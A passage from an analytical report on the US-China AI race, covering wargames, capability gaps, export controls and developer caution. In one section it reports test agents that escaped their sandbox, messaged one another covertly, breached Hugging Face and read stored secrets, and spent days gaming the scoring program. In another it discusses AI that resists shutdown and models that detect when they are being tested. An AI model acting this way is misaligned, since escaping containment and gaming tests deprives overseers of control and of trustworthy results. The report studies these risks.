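Six runs are enough to reveal a disagreement but too few to measure how common each view is. Even if advisers would recommend sabotage in 39 percent of such meetings, the chance that none would recommend it in six meetings is about one in twenty. The exercise also can't show which advice was better, because nobody plays China and the second briefing is written in advance, so China never answers a proposal or retaliates for sabotage.

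#### Mistaking an accident for an attack

The four runs of Robot Insurgency begin with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that have spread through computer networks worldwide.

Before they knew what had caused the crisis, players recommended incompatible responses, depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An American president who guessed wrong could retaliate against China for an accident that was harming China too. Covert sabotage of AI projects could also lead a government to blame the wrong country.

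Many players thought existing capabilities would be inadequate and the government might have to rely on AI companies to analyse the agents. They also wanted backup systems for power, water and other essential services. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference in ten runs with 119 players. In that scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better early warning of outbreaks.

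Early warning and backup systems are useful whoever caused the crisis, and a rival has little reason to fear them. By favoring them, the players came close to Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy. The choice was easier because the players did not have to pay for these measures. Real officials would have to take the money from something else, and RAND's other games suggest that many other needs would compete for it. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 games about AGI's domestic effects, and in nearly all of them players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job too fast for existing support to cope.

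### A cautious leader and a cautious follower

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, runs exercises in which one player acts as the AI systems. Two of its games differed mainly in which government was cautious, and they had opposite endings.

In one game, the American government was more competent and more afraid of AI than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China was the competent and frightened country. Its leaders would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance, the other human players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AI systems won easily.

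A player in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed the pause, China would probably have lost the race without a deal, so it had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even trading partners such as Brazil would not support a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the other game, China wanted the pause but had nothing to offer an American government that expected to win and was not worried about losing control.

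In the model example based on the work of Abraham and colleagues, the less worried government decides the outcome, whether it is ahead or behind. In these games, however, a worried leader could get a less worried follower to cooperate, but a worried follower could not do the same with a less worried leader. If that is right, American beliefs about the danger matter more than Chinese ones for as long as the United States is ahead.

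Two games can't establish this, though. The second began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and one of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The organisers also have a stake in the answer. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and the AI Futures Project says tabletop exercises helped inform the plan. A pause is likely to work in a game whose facilitator already believes it would.

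In the second game, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more valuable. Suppose its factories add 3 percent to the world's stock of AI chips every month. If strikes destroy 70 percent of the stock, one month's production equals 10 percent of what remains. Attacks on data centres, the higher rungs of the escalation ladder in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, could therefore make a war over Taiwan more tempting, a side effect that essays on sabotage tend to miss.

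The AI player won partly by persuasion. Everyone important relied on AI advisers, and the AI systems used conflicts between humans to get their way. No one knows how persuasive real systems would be, and the game assumed an answer. But even if an AI adviser with its own aims isn't superhumanly persuasive, it can do more harm when leaders refuse to share what their advisers tell them.

### Who plays China, and what recurs

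Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in the European Union and one in Singapore, and eight were entirely online. None took place in China. The facilitators noticed that players, who mostly came from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western leaders. Yet they also report that in the games China usually behaved more consistently than the United States and took AI safety at least as seriously. These results show how Western players with an interest in AI imagine the Chinese government, but they are hardly evidence about the government itself.

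Changing the players only partly solves this. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) had senior German, Dutch and French officials play cabinet ministers, but their crisis concerned criminals exploiting a government-backed AI model. In *Red Kraken*, a cyber-strategy game from the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China. It attacked the contractors that move American military supplies, then targeted undefended logistics software to corrupt the information commanders relied on. Such an agent may lack some habits of an American playing a Chinese official, but it could have picked up the same assumptions from its training data. Games in which experienced Chinese officials play China would be more informative than either.

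Without real stakes, players might attack more readily than real decision-makers would because the deaths are imaginary, or agree to a pause more readily because they have no shareholders to answer to. The direction of the error probably differs from one decision to another, so there is no simple way to correct for it.

Three patterns appear in games with quite different rules. Players become more aggressive when they think that coming first brings lasting power, as seen in RAND's discussions and in the attacks by trailing teams in Intelligence Rising. Players find agreements much harder to reach once transformative AI is close, as happened in both Intelligence Rising and the second AI Futures game. Players also repeatedly turn their attention to Taiwan because of the supply of chips, although none of these games was mainly about the island.

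The teams that built the games are not fully independent of one another. Many of their members read the same literature and worry about the same dangers, and RAND's exercises received money from donors who also fund much work on AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. RAND's players split over whether to race or talk, depending on what they thought AGI would do for the country that got it first. This split is the pattern least likely to come from shared assumptions, because the designers gave the players no score to maximise and no ending to reach.

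## How far ahead the United States is, and how long leads last

Players in RAND's crisis exercises wanted to know how long an advantage in AI would last, but could only guess. Researchers answer part of that question by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, estimating how many chips each country has, and recording how soon Chinese developers match each American advance.

### The gap between the best models

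Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed by about eight months.

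CAISI adapted a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. The odds that a model solves a problem are

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

so 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a certain kind of problem half the time, GPT-5.5's odds on it are about 14 to 1, which is a 93 percent chance.

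On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44 and 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, and strong models all score near the top on easy tests. CAISI is part of one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is probably the better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

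Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because a small one may mean only that the test was too easy. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent in the autumn, down from 9 percent in May. But Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 1 percent on GPQA and by more than a third on PortBench.

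Most later estimates in months are a little below CAISI's eight. They include results from a second CAISI study, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and from hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a personal judgement of a newer Chinese model in *On Kimi K3*.

| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
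|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 overall | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted by China Daily, October 2026 | Chinese models generally | 2 to 3 months |

Release dates add some error to estimates of the gap. Capabilities advance in jumps as developers release new models, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 notes that an analyst can measure the gap from the American model just above, the one just below, or a smooth trend line, and prefers the trend line. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only a week before Kimi K3 came out, so a slightly different schedule would have changed the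 apparent gap.

A lead can also shrink when measured in months while growing when measured in capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch's index, that gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that each month now brings more progress.

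Commentators disagree about whether the American lead is shrinking. In September 2026, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* described China as closing the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. A nine-month gap is within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, so neither article is yet evidence of a lasting change.

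### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and American companies often have better ones they haven't released. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because it had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability in safety tests. Under OpenAI's rules, that means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was rated one level lower. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), so for about a month, comparisons of public models left out OpenAI's best one.

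Counting a restricted model can greatly change the measured American lead. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and GPT-5.5 at 41 percent. Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Including it almost doubles the lead, from about 19 points to 36.

Chinese companies may also hold models back, and nobody outside those companies knows for how long. If American developers waited three months before release and Chinese developers waited one, a public gap of six months would mean a real gap of eight. The hidden part of the lead would help an American company's own research immediately, but it would help the American government only if the company shared the model.

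### Chips, money, electricity and people

The United States has a much larger lead in computing hardware than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent. The paper's dataset comes from public reports and covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total, so secret Chinese systems could change the shares.

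| Resource | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 | 75% of the world total | 15% of the world total |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Electricity generated in 2024 | About 4,400 terawatt-hours | About 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Workplace of leading AI researchers, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | About 28% | About 16% |

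The investment figures come from Stanford, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). They leave out government money, which matters more in China. The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers who had papers accepted at a leading conference. Its figures are old, and Stanford finds that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Microsoft used data from its own products to estimate how many people use AI, so its estimate may miss many users in China.

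Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips and has them made in Taiwan. China's main supplier is Huawei. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports tight export controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. China's extra electricity does little for its AI developers while they lack chips to use it, and an American shortage of electricity would leave chips idle.

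AI use across the economy is harder to compare. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, though many of them need no advanced AI. Lower prices may help Chinese models spread. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, a DeepSeek model was the most used in early October 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in 30 days. But large companies often buy directly from American developers, and OpenRouter's figures omit those purchases. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide use matters more than invention, these rough figures deserve more attention than the gap between models.

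### How leads erode

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them. AISI points out that the developer cannot then recall the weights or monitor their use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for download. American companies can also study and use China's open-weight models.

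Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, works even when the rival keeps its weights secret. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

Distillation can copy only what appears in the original model's answers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 browser flaws and found that it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason, which is plausible because American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests. An ability that a company keeps to itself should therefore be harder to imitate.

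Theft and hiring move knowledge between companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese firms. The files could help a rival build better systems, but they did not include a finished model it could run. Hiring is legal and may transfer more, because a researcher also remembers which experiments failed. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

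Smuggling erodes the US lead in hardware. On December 8, 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough for a serious research group but far fewer than the largest American data centres contain. The case does not show how much smuggling went undetected.

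Stopping one Chinese company would not necessarily preserve an American lead. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Because many of the Chinese companies publish their weights, each can build on the others' work.

Particular abilities can spread faster than the average gap suggests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test in which a model attacks a small, weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 completed it three months later, but in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

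### What export controls have done

In October 2022 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, which did AI calculations about as fast as the banned H100 but passed data between chips more slowly. The United States banned the H800 a year later, and Nvidia offered the much slower H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then decided in July to allow sales again. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 does the arithmetic used in training more than six times as fast as the H20.

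These changes form a rough natural experiment, though there is no case of China without controls to compare against. The effect on computing power looks large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24, or around a fifth as much. By then, training the American model Grok 3 had taken about 3.5 × 10^26.

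The effect on the models themselves is much less clear. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in China in November 2025, outscored Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index with about an eightieth of the training compute. It came out nine months later, so its developers could use better methods and learn from other companies' models. A follower evidently needs far less computing power to reach a given level than the company that reached it first. Overtaking the leader would be harder, because the follower would have no more advanced models to learn from.

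Supporters of the controls argue that China would have caught up without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In China Daily, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University says China still needs to catch up in high-end chips, and Yu Xiaohui, who formerly led a government research academy, says developers waste time adapting models to Chinese chips with incompatible software.

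Critics reply that the American lead, measured in months, has hardly grown, and that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to become more efficient and to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the controls probably did help Huawei by shielding it from competition.

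A steady gap fits both accounts, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without the controls. Timing also makes the evidence harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 release on H800s, which Chinese companies could legally buy until late 2023, so the model's success was a poor test of the later ban. The 2025 relaxations will affect models only after companies have installed the chips and trained on them. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, and in 2025 the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20.

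The two sides also judge the controls by different results. If the aim was to stop China from building a model nearly as good as the American ones, the controls have mostly failed. They have done more to limit how many copies of a good model China can run and how many experiments it can do. Those limits would become the more important ones if AI took over AI research.

### What a few months can buy in hacking

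The clearest recent evidence that a lead of months can matter comes from hacking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks after releasing Sol. AISI has measured a longer lag than that for Chinese models, so the United States might for a time have been able to break into networks that China's best models could not.

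Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the attacks took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A government could afford to attack thousands of networks at these prices.

However, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, shows a smaller improvement. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy targets, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The change from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it partly reflects the difficulty of that one test.

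A weaker model can make up some of the difference by trying more often. If a model succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, twelve independent attempts give it a 72 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only one attempt to do about as well. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real defender might notice the second or third attempt, so the better model would have a larger advantage in practice.

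A government with such a lead could steal secrets or plant hidden access in a rival's networks, and some of that access might outlast the lead. It could also use the same model to find and fix security weaknesses in its own systems. These abilities would not let it dictate terms to a nuclear power, but they would be useful in a crisis. A rival that suspected hidden access might also trust its own systems less.

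### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used AI on a large scale in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that a human makes the final decision and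 that he did not know whether Claude had any part in the strike.

If the reports about old intelligence are right, a better model might not have prevented the deaths, because it could have produced the same wrong target. The faster a system proposes targets, the less time officers have to check each one, unless the armed forces assign more people to check them. Until the Pentagon explains what happened, outsiders can't tell how much of the blame belongs to the data, the software or the people who approved the strike.

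The war is weak evidence that a lead of months brings military power. Iran had no advanced AI industry and a much weaker air force, so the United States would have had the advantage anyway. In June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which matched the overall ability of an American model from the previous December, so a rival could have had a model of roughly that quality within months of the war. Downloading a model would not have given the rival the satellites, the bombs or the years of work that had gone into connecting Maven to them.

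### What the figures can't show

All these figures come from a period when people still directed most AI research and rivals could learn from one another's public models. Fully automating AI research could change both conditions. A company might keep its best system secret and use it to build the next one, so rivals could not distill it. Sytsma's model leaves open whether a six-month lead would then fade or compound.

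The gap in months between Chinese and American models has not grown so far, as it should have if leads had begun to compound. AISI measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026, while AI was doing a growing share of the research at American companies. This is weak evidence against the idea that automation is already widening the lead. But the comparison leaves out unreleased models, and training takes so long that much of the research AI did in 2026 will affect only later models.

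Hardware would also matter more. If American and Chinese companies had equally capable AI systems doing research, and the two countries still had their 2025 shares of supercomputing power, the American companies could run about five copies for every Chinese one. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, because experiments could still limit the pace.

CNAS advises Washington to track the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of the best models. Counting chips and power stations would give some warning of a large project, but it would not reveal a company that was already using a much better algorithm.

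## Whether competition makes developers less careful

When leads last only months, a developer that spends an extra half-year on safety could fall behind. Critics of racing think this pressure makes developers careless and so raises the risk of losing control of AI. Their case depends heavily on that claim, because losing control would hurt the winner of a race as well as the loser.

### Three risks of a race

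Rendall and colleagues argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs three risks. Its rival might win. The race might cause a war, since it would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions and make them fear a sudden shift in power. The developers might also lose control of the system they built.

Losing control of a superintelligence could leave every state weaker. By contrast, a rival that wins the race gains what the other state loses, and even a war can leave one side stronger than the other. A superintelligence adds to a state's power only if it does what the state wants, and training can't guarantee that. Developers reward a system for what it does without knowing why it does it, so it might behave well in every test and pursue a different goal once in use. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Because almost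 any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist its owner and seize whatever it needed, and coming second in the race would not protect the other country.

Nobody knows how likely power-seeking AI is to emerge. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that it would do so by 2043. This danger is a reason not to race only if haste makes it worse, since a danger that was just as great at any speed would be a reason never to build superintelligence.

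Competition could make developers less careful in several ways. A race would leave less time for safety research and draw people and money away from it. Secrecy would make joint research harder and keep the public from debating the risks. Officials who feared defeat might also accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

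The number of competitors matters too, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will go ahead, even if none of them hurries.

### What insiders report

Miles Brundage argues in the Perry World House collection that AI companies are already cutting corners to keep up with each other. He expects the harm to grow as the technology advances. Inadequate testing might put a flawed product on sale today, but could cause a catastrophic security failure in a more capable system. Brundage's time at OpenAI gives his opinion some weight, but the collection's editors treat the effects of competitive pressure as an open question.

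Many people still working in the industry feel this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Because the signatories volunteered, they may not be typical of their colleagues. They also described pressure not to slow down, which isn't quite the same as pressure to skip precautions. A company can develop AI as fast as possible and still hire more safety researchers, as long as their work doesn't delay its models.

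A better test would compare how long companies spent checking a model when a competitor was close behind with how long they spent when none was. Without that comparison, the most detailed evidence comes from accidents.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well some of its models could hack, AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared service for installing software, used it to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and went looking for answers to the test.

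Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel during one week. Agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

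Much of this came from problems that a developer with no competitors would also have faced. During an earlier training run, agents sometimes earned rewards by exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, so the training reinforced the habit. Researchers have seen AI systems exploit reward rules for at least a decade. The agents also rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

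Other causes look more like a lack of care. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had left such protections off to see what the models could do. That is a sensible reason, but the absence of these protections made containment more important.

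Staff also missed several chances to stop the test. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the software service and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents had set up a new message board.

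OpenAI blames poor communication for letting a test continue after a warning, though one would also expect this from a company in a hurry. It says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Companies without close competitors have failures like that too. But OpenAI had reasons not to blame haste, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it only days before it published its account. Competition is therefore a plausible cause of the decisions to carry on, but much less plausible as a cause of the cheating.

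Outsiders would need more access than they have had to settle whether competition makes developers less careful. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, search the training data and interview staff. The interviews would be the most useful for judging the role of competition, because records of what the agents did can't show why an employee let them continue.

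Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes another incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. These incidents do little to show which of the two explanations is right, because all three companies face the same technical problem and compete, and there is no leading developer without rivals to compare them with.

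The problem is at least likely to get harder. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

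### Companies that slowed down

Competition does not always override caution. After the breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted.

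The pause was short for at least one model. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing its part in the breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable limits that outsiders could check. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match its developers' intentions, and to guard its weights against theft.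 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment.

Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) thinks competition can even encourage caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) likes this effect but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which spurs others to do the same. Both effects are probably real. Competition for staff rewards safety measures that applicants can see, but it may do much less to encourage internal tests that outsiders never hear about.

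### How little one delay changes

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's delay would have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. His median estimate of the effect is two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one model's pretraining until January while its other research continued, and the pretraining can presumably use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

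Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
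| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it applies again with each new model and slows the AI systems that do the research. The effect is still limited, because companies would keep using their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All these estimates use versions of the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm one another. The group itself wants a much longer slowdown.

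The figure of two to three days is mainly evidence that a narrow pause achieves little. A company that stopped all its research for six weeks would lose far more ground, but the first dangerous system would not necessarily arrive six weeks later. The delay would be only three weeks if the company had been three weeks ahead of a competitor that kept its pace, and there would be no delay if the company had been behind. A lone pause can postpone the first dangerous system by no more than the leader's margin over the next developer, unless others slow down too. A report that Fudan University summarises makes a similar argument and proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together.

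Slowing down could still be worthwhile when rivals don't. A safer model is less likely to cause a disaster even if it arrives second, and better security makes it harder to steal. Lifland also thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate.

### When a lead would buy time

Some advocates of racing agree that losing control of AI is a danger, but see it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

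Amodei's account of when safety work is useful strengthens this argument. In the September essay he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so a month of research just before AI becomes dangerous could be worth more than a month several years earlier. Developers near the front have the best models to study.

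The lead would have to be long enough, though. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if the American companies spent their whole lead on safety, they would barely get the one year at the low end of his estimate. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than any plausible American lead.

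The United States could use its lead over China for safety work only if its developers slowed down together. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so another American company would probably overtake the first to stop long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei wants American developers to slow down together, but warns that some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. The lead would also disappear if a rival stole the model while its owner was making it safe.

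Getting ahead gives a company more time for safety work only if it skips less than that to get there. If a company skips six weeks of safety work to gain six weeks on its competitor, and later uses those weeks for safety, it has only postponed the work. The delay might be worthwhile if Amodei is right about better models. But if the competitor also skips six weeks, neither gets ahead and both have done less safety work.

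The leader would then have to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A company might find it just as hard, because its lead would be most valuable commercially just when the company was supposed to give up part of it.

Finally, a pause by the leader would not make the rival's AI safe. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use its advantage to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack before the American system was finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it with acceptable losses. The leader could instead publish what it had learned about safety, which would help even a hostile rival. The rival would have good reason to adopt new precautions that were quick and easy, but it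 would face the same temptation to skip any that took months.

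## What Washington and Beijing say and do

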